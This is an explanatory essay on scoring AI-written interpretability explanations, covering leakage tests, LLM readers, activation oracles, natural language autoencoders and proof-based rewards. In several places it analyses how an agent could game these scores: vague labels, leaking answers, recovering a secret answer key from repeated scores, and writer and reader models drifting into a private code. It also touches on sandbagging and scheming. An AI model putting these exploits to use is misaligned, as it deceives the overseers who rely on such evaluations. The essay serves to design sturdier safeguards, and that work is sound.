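An explanation can give away the model's answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what happens to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The explanation said that they are likely to be exhausted, and the model's answer was "exhaustion". An estimated 85% of the human-written explanations for questions like this also gave away the answer, so discarding all such explanations would leave very few.

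Hase and colleagues instead show a reader the explanation without the question. If the reader can name the answer, the explanation leaks. They then calculate the gain separately for the two groups and average the results:

*leakage-adjusted score = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with the others)*

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 10 points. The ordinary gain is 17 points, but the adjusted score is 5. In one experiment, the reader correctly predicted 94% of a model's answers, yet the adjusted score was −16 points because the explanations that did not leak were misleading.

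The reader in these experiments was a small language model, and it missed many leaks. Three of the researchers read a sample in its place and found leaks in 87 of the 214 explanations that it had passed. An agent could learn to write leaks that the small model misses. Training models to raise the score while penalising leaks brought little improvement. With the more stable of two training methods, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was significant.

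A simpler remedy is to test readers on inputs other than the explained one, since the answer for one input is of limited use on another. But the explanation can still leak information about the test. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) replaced a classifier's category names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent their language-model readers from guessing. An "explanation" that only gave the real name of each category then beat all the genuine methods. The researchers recommend using this kind of leak as a baseline to show when a method does no better.

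The choice of test inputs also affects the score. If a model is usually right, a well-informed reader can predict its answers just by answering the questions. Hase and Bansal therefore chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so that a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. In Hong and Roth's study, some follow-up questions changed only a word of the original, such as "all" to "some". Readers correctly predicted the model's answers to these questions 82% of the time without explanations and 84% with them.

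An agent may also be able to influence the questions used to test its explanation. Chen and colleagues generated questions from the explanation and dropped any that it did not help to answer, so a narrow explanation would be tested only on narrow questions. They therefore measured breadth separately. Hase and Bansal made readers predict the model's output for every input, which removes the advantage of saying little. If the agent knows the inputs in advance, it can write the model's answers into its explanation, so the evaluator should draw the inputs after the agent submits it.

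Other explanations persuade readers without informing them. One of Hong and Roth's volunteers changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading a plausible comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs. People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between how plausible people found an explanation and how well it predicted the model's behavior. In Hase and Bansal's study, people's ratings of explanations also failed to predict which ones helped. An evaluator should therefore reward explanations that lead to correct predictions rather than those that people rate highly.

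The evaluator could also ask readers how sure they are and penalise confident mistakes. Suppose Hong and Roth's readers had been 60% sure of every prediction before seeing the explanations and 90% sure afterwards. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, would have risen from 0.24 to 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the evaluator would have penalised the explanations even though accuracy rose.

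Another check is to replace the explanation with one written without access to the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with those of an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, from 0.30–0.36 to 0.28–0.33, so another model could supply much of the reasoning that helped readers. An agent rewarded only for improving on the swapped explanation's gain would have to find out something specific to the model.

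### What it costs to measure a gain

Human readers are expensive because accuracy is a noisy measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to make about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [A₀(1 − A₀) + A₁(1 − A₁)] / (A₁ − A₀)²*

predictions. For a rise from 70% to 75%, this is 7.84 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250 in each group. A rise from 70% to 82% would take only about 195, but confirming the two-point gain in Hong and Roth's study would take about 9,200.

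Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person for 20 test predictions, so two groups of 63 people could make the required 1,250 predictions per group for about £380. However, the formula assumes that all predictions are independent, which they aren't, because some people are much better at the task than others. With the standard deviation of 17 points between people that Baer and colleagues planned for, detecting a five-point gain takes about 188 people per group and costs roughly £1,130 in total. The actual standard deviation among people with perfect heatmaps was 24 points, which would nearly double the cost.

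This is affordable for checking a finished method. Colin and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one method on one task at about $50, although with 30 people they could detect only large effects. Training an agent might take 10,000 explanations. Even if every explanation were compared with the same group of readers who saw none, testing each to this standard would cost over £5 million. It would also take nearly two million participants, because people who have already learned about the model can't be reused.

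Training can use unreliable scores for individual explanations because random errors average out over many rewards. Using one reader per explanation would cost only £30,000, but each score would typically be off by 17 points or more, and the agent would need many more attempts to learn from differences of five points. A search loop that kept the highest score would mostly select explanations that happened to get good readers. Each round of training would also have to wait for people to finish, which took a median of 12 minutes in Baer and colleagues' study, not counting recruitment. Researchers who train on this kind of score have used automated readers instead, as in Hase and colleagues' work and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

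### Is a lookup table an explanation?

Suppose an agent submits a table of the model's answers to every possible input. A reader could predict the model perfectly by looking up each answer, without learning anything about how it works. If we judged explanations only by how well they help people predict the model, no explanation could score higher than this table.

In practice, a complete table is usually too large to write or use. A model that reads 20 yes-or-no attributes has about a million possible inputs, so a table of 1,000 answers would help with about one random input in a thousand. A rule such as "yes if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain" covers all of them in one line. Testing on unseen inputs therefore favours rules over tables when there are many possible inputs. A table of only 32 lines would be enough for a test with 32 inputs known in advance, which is the most that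 anyone faced in a round of Hase and Bansal's study.

This answers the objection only for large models and limited readers, since someone with a searchable copy of the full table would still predict perfectly. The working standard also addresses the objection by requiring predictions about interventions. A table of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers would not show the effect of swapping Texas for California inside the model. An agent could add interventions to the table, but covering the effect of switching off each pair of 1,000 latents would take about 500,000 more rows per input, and a description of the mechanism would be much shorter.

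A critic could still argue that understanding includes being able to state the reason. Baer and colleagues treat prediction as one of several abilities that are evidence of understanding, and they found that some people who predicted the AI well described the wrong rule. These people may have relied on something that correlated with the correct rule, or they may have followed the correct rule without being able to describe it. Testing them on curves where the correct rule and the one they described give different answers would help distinguish these possibilities.

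Inputs far from the original can separate rules in the same way, as the French translations did for the "living room" latent. But Mayne and colleagues warn against going too far. Suppose a model explains its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights as two grams and one gram. To predict whether the model will say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader also needs to know what weight it assigns to the bill, so a wrong prediction would not show that the explanation was bad. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two attributes of a record in their tests, which avoids this problem but cannot show how far an explanation generalises. An evaluator could increase the distance in steps and record where the explanation stops improving predictions.

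Interventions provide different evidence from a model's answers to new questions, because an agent may describe the model's behaviour well enough to predict those answers after only chatting with it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which step in a model's written reasoning had influenced a later step, and determined the right answer by experimenting on the model. People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading the model's reasoning barely helped, so an explanation that let people answer such questions could improve their accuracy a lot.

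## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Human readers cost too much to judge every explanation that an agent writes during training, so researchers often use a language model instead. The model makes predictions from an explanation, and the explanation scores well if the predictions are right. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this scoring can cost less than a cent per explanation. The same model can also take thousands of tests, because it starts each one with no memory of the last.

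Most of these scores apply to a label, a short description of what one neuron or SAE latent responds to. A good label helps a reader predict when that neuron or latent will be active, which is a much narrower task than predicting what the whole model will do.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., OpenAI, 2023) introduced the basic procedure. GPT-4 received some texts along with a neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a label for the neuron. GPT-4 then received the label and some texts without the activations, and predicted the activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

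Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We won't stop now" are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A reader that predicts 0, 0, 5 and 0 gets a perfect correlation of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If it also predicts 5 on "We", the correlation falls to 0.58.

The team labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

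Simulation is slow because the reader must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues, mostly at the research group EleutherAI, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the reader sees a text and judges whether it activates the latent. In fuzzing, the reader sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. A label that gives the right word but omits its context can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection, so the team recommends using both.

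People also rated how well 81 labels described the texts that activated the latents. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The agreement is fairly good, but people's ratings only weakly predict which explanations help them.

### How a vague label can score well

EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a detection test uses 100 texts that activate the latent, 50 with "don't stop" and 50 with "won't stop", and 100 texts that don't activate it. Assume also that the reader applies every label perfectly and that one random text in 200 contains "stop". The table shows the reader's average accuracy with three labels, first when the non-activating texts are random and then when they all contain "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop".

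| Label | Random texts (%) | Near misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100 | 100 |
| "stop" | 99.75 | 50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 75 | 75 |

With random texts, an agent that had found the vague label would gain only a quarter of a point by working out the exact rule, and would lose almost 25 points by submitting the overly narrow label. With near misses, the vague label does no better than guessing. The weakness is therefore in the choice of test texts, and Paulo and colleagues agree that non-activating texts need to be selected better.

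Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the most strongly activating texts were concise and specific but missed many of the weaker activations. A test that also used only the strongest activations would not reveal the omission.

### High scores that failed other tests

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the OpenAI labels that had scored at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and checked whether those fitted the label.

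Only 64% of the examples that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated a neuron fitted its label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons, so the labels did contain information.

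Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score. The correlation may be low partly because all of the labels had simulation scores in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. But an agent that raised a label's simulation score from 0.8 to 0.9 would not necessarily have improved the label. The original score used only ten texts per neuron, five of them random, so it rarely included a text that would show that a label was too broad.

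Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, they selected neurons with labels about locations, ran the model on a sentence about a country's capital, and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on a sentence about another country. If the neurons carried the location, the model should then name that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words had a much larger effect, so some neurons did carry the relevant information.

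These results concern single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Paulo and colleagues found that labels for SAE latents score much better. However, a label can accurately describe a latent's inputs and still omit its effect. Paulo and colleagues found one latent that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

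For such cases, they devised intervention scoring. The reader sees text that the model wrote with the latent switched on and text that it wrote normally, and the score is how much more likely the reader finds the label given the first text than given the second. A strong enough intervention makes a model repeat itself, which is easy to describe, so they compare only interventions of equal strength. Latents from a trained SAE scored differently from random ones. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so an agent rewarded for fuzzing alone would have little reason to explain such latents.

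### An agent, a one-shot method and human experts

An agent that can run experiments should be able to write better labels than a model that sees one batch of examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this with Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. They first examined Delphi's one-shot labels for 50 latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and judged 19 of the labels inadequate. Seven of those fitted the latent's activations poorly, and another seven described the latent's inputs when its effect on the output explained it better.

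They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could write its own test texts, steer the model with the latent, score its label and revise it. Human interpretability researchers labelled the same latents with similar tools. The table gives average scores over 27 latents. The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to texts that activate the latent than to other texts.

| Labels from | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Embedding (%) | Average (%) |
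|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one attempt | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the scores have a ceiling because many latents have no clean meaning. Features can be split between latents or absorbed by them, so a careful label needs qualifications that a language model finds hard to apply. This may be true of some latents, but it does not explain one of their examples. Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Because the human label still included "so far", a competent reader should have recognised the same "so far" texts with either label. The lower score seems to be mostly the fault of the reader, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5.

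The study is small, and the researchers judged the human labels better by criteria that the experts had followed when writing those labels. The agent's use of the score is clearer evidence. On one latent, it tested four theories and then reworded the label 45 times for a gain of 2%. It rarely used steering, because finding a latent's effect on the output did not raise detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi.

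A low score can come from a bad label, a weak reader or a latent with no simple meaning. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* removes bad labels as a cause by scoring latents without written labels. For example, one could show a reader several texts that activate a latent and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. Such a score could suit an agent that designs SAEs, though latents for single words would still score well, as they do on label scores for random language models. The score cannot be used to reward an agent for explaining a latent, because it does not test an explanation.

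Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report that agents improve on one-shot labels. Their system writes texts that should and should not activate a latent, measures the activations, and revises its label up to four times. Some revisions look like real improvements. For example, one latent's first label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, while the revised label correctly described the texts as informal French.

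One of the revised labels ranked first for 79% of latents with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But up to four revised labels competed against each original. If all five labels were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. The revised labels probably resemble one another, which would lower that figure towards 50%, so the two stronger models may have made real progress, but we can't tell from the win rates alone. The ranking also used the same seven metrics that had guided the revisions.

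### Training models to describe activations

The scores in the examples so far guided a search, but a score can also be used to train the model that writes the explanations. In 2024, the research organisation Transluce generated many candidate descriptions of neurons, scored them automatically, and trained a smaller language model to write descriptions like the best ones. A model trained this way would also learn any bias in the score.

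Later systems describe a whole activation instead of a single neuron. For example, researchers train activation oracles to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle identified a secret word from the activations of a model that hinted at the word but never said it. A related design, the predictive concept decoder, first reduces the activation to a few active concepts, so its answers have to depend on those concepts.

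Models trained to describe activations can answer correctly without revealing anything about the model under study. An activation usually contains enough information to reconstruct the nearby text, and the describing model can then reason about that text itself. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions such as which currency a country uses. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to read activations got 64% right on average, the same as the ordinary model given the original text and no activations. With a Ministral model, the ordinary version did better, by 68% to 61%. In another experiment, the describing model had knowledge that the target model lacked, and it often used that knowledge to answer.

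A reward for correct answers would therefore train an agent to guess well from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that such guessing explains many apparent successes. It also reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* used training questions that could not be answered by paraphrasing the nearby text, and obtained modest improvements on both problems.

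### Can the writer and reader settle on a private code?

Natural language autoencoders need no questions with known answers. If the copy that writes the descriptions receives an activation *h* and the copy that reads them produces *ĥ*, the writer's reward is essentially

*reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²*

The reader also learns during training, unlike the fixed reader in detection or fuzzing. The writer and reader could therefore come to use words in ways no human would understand. In early runs by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text sometimes became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. They prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, and by penalising the writer for drifting too far from its usual language.

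To test for a hidden code, the researchers reworded the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and then had the reader rebuild the activations. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording or order. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow during training. The researchers still think enough optimisation would probably produce a code.

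They also edited some descriptions to test whether the content affected the model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. Steering the model with the difference between the two activations made it end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. The description therefore contained information about something that affects what the model writes, although the edit did not control the output reliably.

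However, rewording preserves false statements, so it can't reveal whether the reader relies on them. If the reader has learned what the writer's false statements imply about the activation, a French translation will work just as well as the original.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that this concern is realistic. It describes two autoencoders trained for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One began with Claude's ordinary summaries, and the other with statements that Claude had deliberately made false. Another Claude model then judged the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions against the text.

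| Starting summaries | Explained variance after training | True claims before training (%) | True claims after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The reward hardly distinguished the two, and it made the ordinary autoencoder less truthful. One reason may be that both correctly quoted the last word of the text. Removing the paragraph about that word badly damages reconstruction, while removing the other paragraphs makes little difference. The false claims may also have carried some information, for example by getting the general theme right. In a separate run, the researchers added a useless sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage to every starting summary, and training removed it within 100 rounds.

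### Invented detail

The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 produced claims that were true much more often than those of these small ones, although its explained variance was lower, at 0.61. About 64% of its claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about specific details. Its rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

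An investigator can use such descriptions by looking for themes that recur across many tokens and confirming them with other methods. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the team to training examples in which only the prompts had been translated into English. An agent rewarded for each plausible description would have no reason to confirm the themes with other methods.

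In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B and measured how well the descriptions helped with several tasks, such as identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer. Every measure improved greatly in the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, the scores on those two tasks declined while reconstruction kept improving. A description that repeats the original text would also help rebuild the activation, so rewarding reconstruction can push out information that an auditor would want.

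Some of the descriptions contained more than Qwen could report from the text. Qwen was better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. Claude Opus 4.8 read the essay and did much better than Qwen did with either source, so the descriptions' advantage over the essay depends on the model being studied.

Descriptions have done worse on the working standard's main test, which is predicting what a model will do. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment in which several activation-based methods, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Scores on their own test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer also stopped improving after the first 100 rounds. They suggest that activations may contain little information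 about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

To reduce invented detail, they added a language model judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using it only for a final 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions shifted to vague, hedged claims, probably because such claims are rarely false.

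## How could a reward be made harder to earn without understanding?

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded descriptions for being true, the descriptions became vague. Fixing one flaw in a reward can create another, so some researchers have looked for rewards that are hard for an agent to earn without learning how the model works.

### Tasks the inventor has never seen

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post from March 2025, divides interpretability research between two AI agents. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, is one of its authors. The proposal works as follows:

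1. A research agent develops an interpretability method, using some practice tasks. The method is a piece of code, such as one that trains an SAE.
2. The method examines the target model's weights and activations without knowing what task will follow, and stores what it finds.
3. A second agent attempts new tasks, once without the method and once with the method and its stored findings. This agent stays the same throughout.
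4. The research agent earns a reward for any improvement in the second agent's results and for any computation saved.

The post writes the reward as an average over tasks *t* and over the inputs *x* of each task:

*R = average over t of Rₜ( average over x of I(x, t, v) )*

Here *I* is the method, *v* is what it stored about the model in advance, and *Rₜ* scores the result on task *t*. Suppose the second agent gets 70% of its predictions right with 100 units of computation, and the method raises this to 78% with 40 units. If each unit saved is worth 0.001, the reward is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14. If each unit is worth 0.01, the reward is 0.68, nearly all of it for saving computation, and the research agent would do better to look for methods that use less computation than for more accurate ones. The post acknowledges that finding the right value per unit by trial and error might take too many resources.

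A good task takes a lot of compute to solve from the model's behaviour, takes little to check, and is in principle easier for someone who knows the model's internals. For example, the task could be to predict how much each of ten worked examples in a prompt contributes to the model's accuracy. The usual measure, the Shapley value, averages an example's effect over different combinations of the others, so computing it exactly requires testing the model on all 1,024 subsets. The evaluator can do this once and use the answers to score any number of methods. Other proposed tasks are to predict which new training example would improve the model most and to estimate how well the model would perform with the best possible prompt.

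The post rules out language models as judges because the agent would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. This excludes some tasks that are very important for safety. For example, an agent could not be rewarded directly for finding situations where a model behaves badly, because recognising bad behaviour requires a judge.

This design blocks two exploits that work on ordinary task scores. The research agent cannot weaken the baseline, because it does not control how the second agent works without the method. It also cannot earn much reward from a probe trained for one task, because the next task will be different. A probe for something general, such as the model's confidence, might still help on many tasks, but by the post's standard, that would be a real discovery about the model.

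The printed pseudocode leaves other ways to earn reward without understanding. It gives the second agent access to the model only in the run with the method, so some of the improvement could come from being able to question the model at all. A fair comparison would allow the same access in both runs. The pseudocode also doesn't count the computation used to examine the model in advance, so a method could send the model millions of prompts and store the answers. And although the research agent never sees the test tasks, each round of training uses its average reward on them, which gradually fits the agent to those tasks. The evaluator therefore needs another set of tasks that training never uses. The post suggests that about 25 tasks would be enough for training, validation and a final test.

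The post reports no experiment, but it does estimate where this kind of research would level off after its first successes:

| Outcome | Probability (%) |
|---|---|
| A complete translation of the network into understandable parts | 5 |
| New kinds of circuits or features that account for most of the model's performance | 35 |
| A collection of task-specific tools that offer no systematic insight | 25 |
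| Purely behavioural methods that beat interpretability on every reward | 15 |
| Something else | 20 |

By this estimate, the reward is as likely to produce behavioural methods or tools without insight (40% together) as anything resembling understanding (also 40%). The post suggests preventing the two bad outcomes by penalising the length of the stored findings, or by using a more general measure of how well an explanation compresses what it explains.

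### Shorter proofs

One way to measure compression is by how much an explanation shortens a proof about the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some number *b*. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher *b*, or both.

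"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each trained from a different random start to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. A computer can establish a model's exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which takes no understanding of the model. At the other extreme, a proof that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work but is useless.

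The team then worked out how the models solve the task. Each model gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, largely ignores the order of the numbers, and copies whatever it attends to most. A proof can therefore skip most inputs. For example, the input (12, 50, 7, 30) can be replaced by simpler lists that keep the largest number and the last number and use at most one other value, such as (12, 50, 12, 30) and (7, 50, 7, 30). If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right.

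The table shows four of the team's 102 proof strategies, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (%) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9 | 141 trillion |
| Check the simpler lists | 95.3 | 34 million |
| Also use how attention depends on a number's size | 70.2 | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9 | 2 million |

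The refinement relies on knowing that some parts of the calculation barely change with some of the inputs. It doubles the guarantee for about the same amount of work, and a reward for understanding should reflect this kind of gain.

Gross and colleagues also found that shorter proofs left fewer of the model's parameters unexplained. This is partly true by construction, since a proof that assumes less about the model has more cases to check. Applying the same strategy to all the models gives better evidence. Some strategies treat the attention pattern as a single simple component, which is more accurate for some models than for others. These strategies gave higher guarantees for the models that fitted this description better, although the proofs were equally long.

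*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general form of this test. A verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation, which can come from any source, and returns a guaranteed bound. A reward based on the bound would have no sampling error and no judge to flatter, and padding the explanation would make the proof longer. The evaluator would still have to specify how much proof length matters, or the agent could choose one of the two extremes. For example, a limit of 100 million operations would rule out trying every input and favour the proof that guarantees 95.3%.

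But a proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose an explanation leaves an error of 0.1 in each of 100 components. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they typically add up to about 1. But unless the explanation rules out all the errors having the same sign, the proof must allow for a total of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

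An agent could therefore understand a large model well and earn nothing. The models studied had only one layer and one attention head, and even for these, the proofs led to no new kind of insight. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Counting bits of surprise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, has proposed a measure that needs no guarantee. Its surprise accounting adds the information needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains once a reader accepts it:

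*total = bits to state the explanation + bits of surprise left*

A lower total is better. Surprise is calculated as in Voita and Titov's test of probes. If the reader gave an outcome a probability of *p*, that outcome adds −log₂ *p* bits.

Suppose that a model has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about patients, half of them with "yes". A reader with no explanation gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so the answers cost 1,000 bits. Now suppose that the rule "yes if the patient is over 60 and has chest pain" takes 40 bits to state and gives the right answer 95% of the time. A reader who trusts it to that extent pays 0.074 bits for each of the 950 answers that follow the rule and 4.32 bits for each of the 50 exceptions, 286 bits in all. The table compares this rule with some alternatives, whose lengths and accuracies are also invented:

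| Explanation | Accuracy (%) | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Yes" is likelier for older patients | 70 | 15 | 881 | 896 |
| The rule | 95 | 40 | 286 | 326 |
| The rule with one exception | 99 | 70 | 81 | 151 |
| The rule with many exceptions | 99.9 | 250 | 11 | 261 |
| A list of all the answers | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The list of answers, which would score best on prediction alone, is no better here than no explanation. The vague claim also does poorly. How much detail is worth including depends on how much behaviour there is to explain. With 10,000 questions, the rule with many exceptions would take 364 bits and the rule with one exception would take 878.

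An agent could lower the total by changing the language. If one short word meant "over 60 and has chest pain", the rule would take only a few bits to state, but the explanation would just have moved into the word's definition. The evaluator therefore has to fix the language in advance or add the length of any new definitions to the total. Even then, a measure of simplicity can favour the wrong simplification. For example, absorption reduces the number of active latents in an SAE, which makes the latents less accurate.

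The patient rule also doesn't describe the model's internals, and an agent could have found it by chatting with the model. The evaluator could reward knowledge of the mechanism by including the effects of interventions among the outcomes to be explained. A reader who knew only the patient rule would be surprised by most of these effects.

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* describes ARC's aim as a single measure that could compare very different methods, such as circuits and ways of breaking down a model's weights, on equal terms. The post argues that unseen tasks are preferable because they require no theoretical breakthrough. A simple length penalty might be enough to supplement them, but an agent could store unreadable code as compactly as a readable rule.

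### Safeguards for existing scores

Evaluators can also make existing scores harder to exploit. The simplest safeguard is to subtract the score of a randomised control. A very flexible mapping then earns little, because it does almost as well on a network with random weights. The same is true of a dictionary so large that a few random latents match any given concept by chance.

The evaluator has to choose the control, because an agent that could influence it would gain by making it worse. For example, an agent might widen its margin over the control by shrinking the dictionary, since a smaller one would contain fewer chance matches. Subtraction also doesn't prevent some exploits, such as training one latent for each concept in the test, which works because those latents do score higher than random ones.

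A secret test set blocks that exploit, as well as printed answers and memorised lists of planted behaviours. But an agent can work out secret answers from its scores. If the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the agent learns its exact accuracy each time, it can change one answer per attempt and see whether the score goes up or down. After 101 attempts it knows every answer. AlphaEvolve's search for probes tried about 2,500 designs, enough to recover a much longer answer key this way.

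New questions in every round prevent this, provided that all candidates in a round get the same questions, so that none wins because its questions were easier. Changing the questions does not help when one trick works on every question of that type. For example, an agent that reads the traces of narrow finetuning can do so on models it has never seen, and a vague label for a latent will pass any number of tests that use random texts.

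Another safeguard is to keep some scores out of training and use them only to check the result. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* gives an example from a related field, in which agents looked for ways to make models less prone to failures such as deception. Their best method against deception improved the model's results on safety benchmarks. The improvement held up when Anthropic checked it with Petri, an automated audit based on long conversations with a model, and when it tried the method on a model 4.5 times as large. Anthropic notes that Petri is only a proxy for misalignment in the real world, and that it did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

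Such a check stays independent only while nobody uses it to choose between results. If a team runs ten searches and keeps the one with the best check score, luck inflates that score too. The check should also have different weaknesses from the training score. Fuzzing would be a poor check on an agent trained to write labels that do well at detection, because neither score tests what a latent does to the model's output. Intervention scoring does test this, so it would be a better check.

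### Unreadable methods and scarce tasks

A method could pass all of these tests and still mean nothing to a person. One commenter on *Prospects for Alignment Automation* wrote that the process might well automate some kind of research, but not necessarily interpretability research. The author agreed that the result might not be an interpretability method in the current sense. The method would have to work from the model's weights, and the second agent would have to be able to use it without further training. Since that agent is an AI, the stored findings could be numbers that it can query but no person can read.

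People with such a tool could predict what the model will do, but only as they could by looking up answers in a table. This may be enough for a developer who wants to know which jailbreaks will work. It is less useful for finding a fault that no task covers, because the person looking has to notice something strange without knowing what to ask.

If the result has to be readable, people have to help evaluate it. Experts could test the finished method, and their results could be one of the scores kept out of training. Barez proposes measuring both the errors experts catch and how efficiently they reach decisions.

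It may also be hard to find enough tasks. If 25 tasks are split evenly three ways, about eight are left for the final test. That is few if methods that do well on one task often do badly on another, as happened across the eight measurements in SAEBench. Adding tasks is difficult because a computer must be able to check each answer without a judge. Most of the post's examples concern accuracy, confidence or the effect of training data, and what a method learns from them may not carry over to the questions that worry safety researchers.

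The post says the stored findings should help distinguish a model that underperforms on purpose from one that simply fails, since both this question and the training tasks depend on what the model can do. The post also says there is no clear reason to expect the findings to help detect a model that schemes towards a distant goal, if the scheme extends far beyond the length of any input in the training tasks.

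### Choosing what to investigate

An agent can earn all these rewards by answering a given question well, but it earns nothing for noticing that a different question matters more. Researchers call this ability taste, and it affects small decisions as well as the choice of a project. Jacob Pfau, an AI safety researcher, points out that even a well-defined coding task involves dozens of judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns look interesting enough to report. An evaluator cannot check these judgements separately, because they occur throughout the work.

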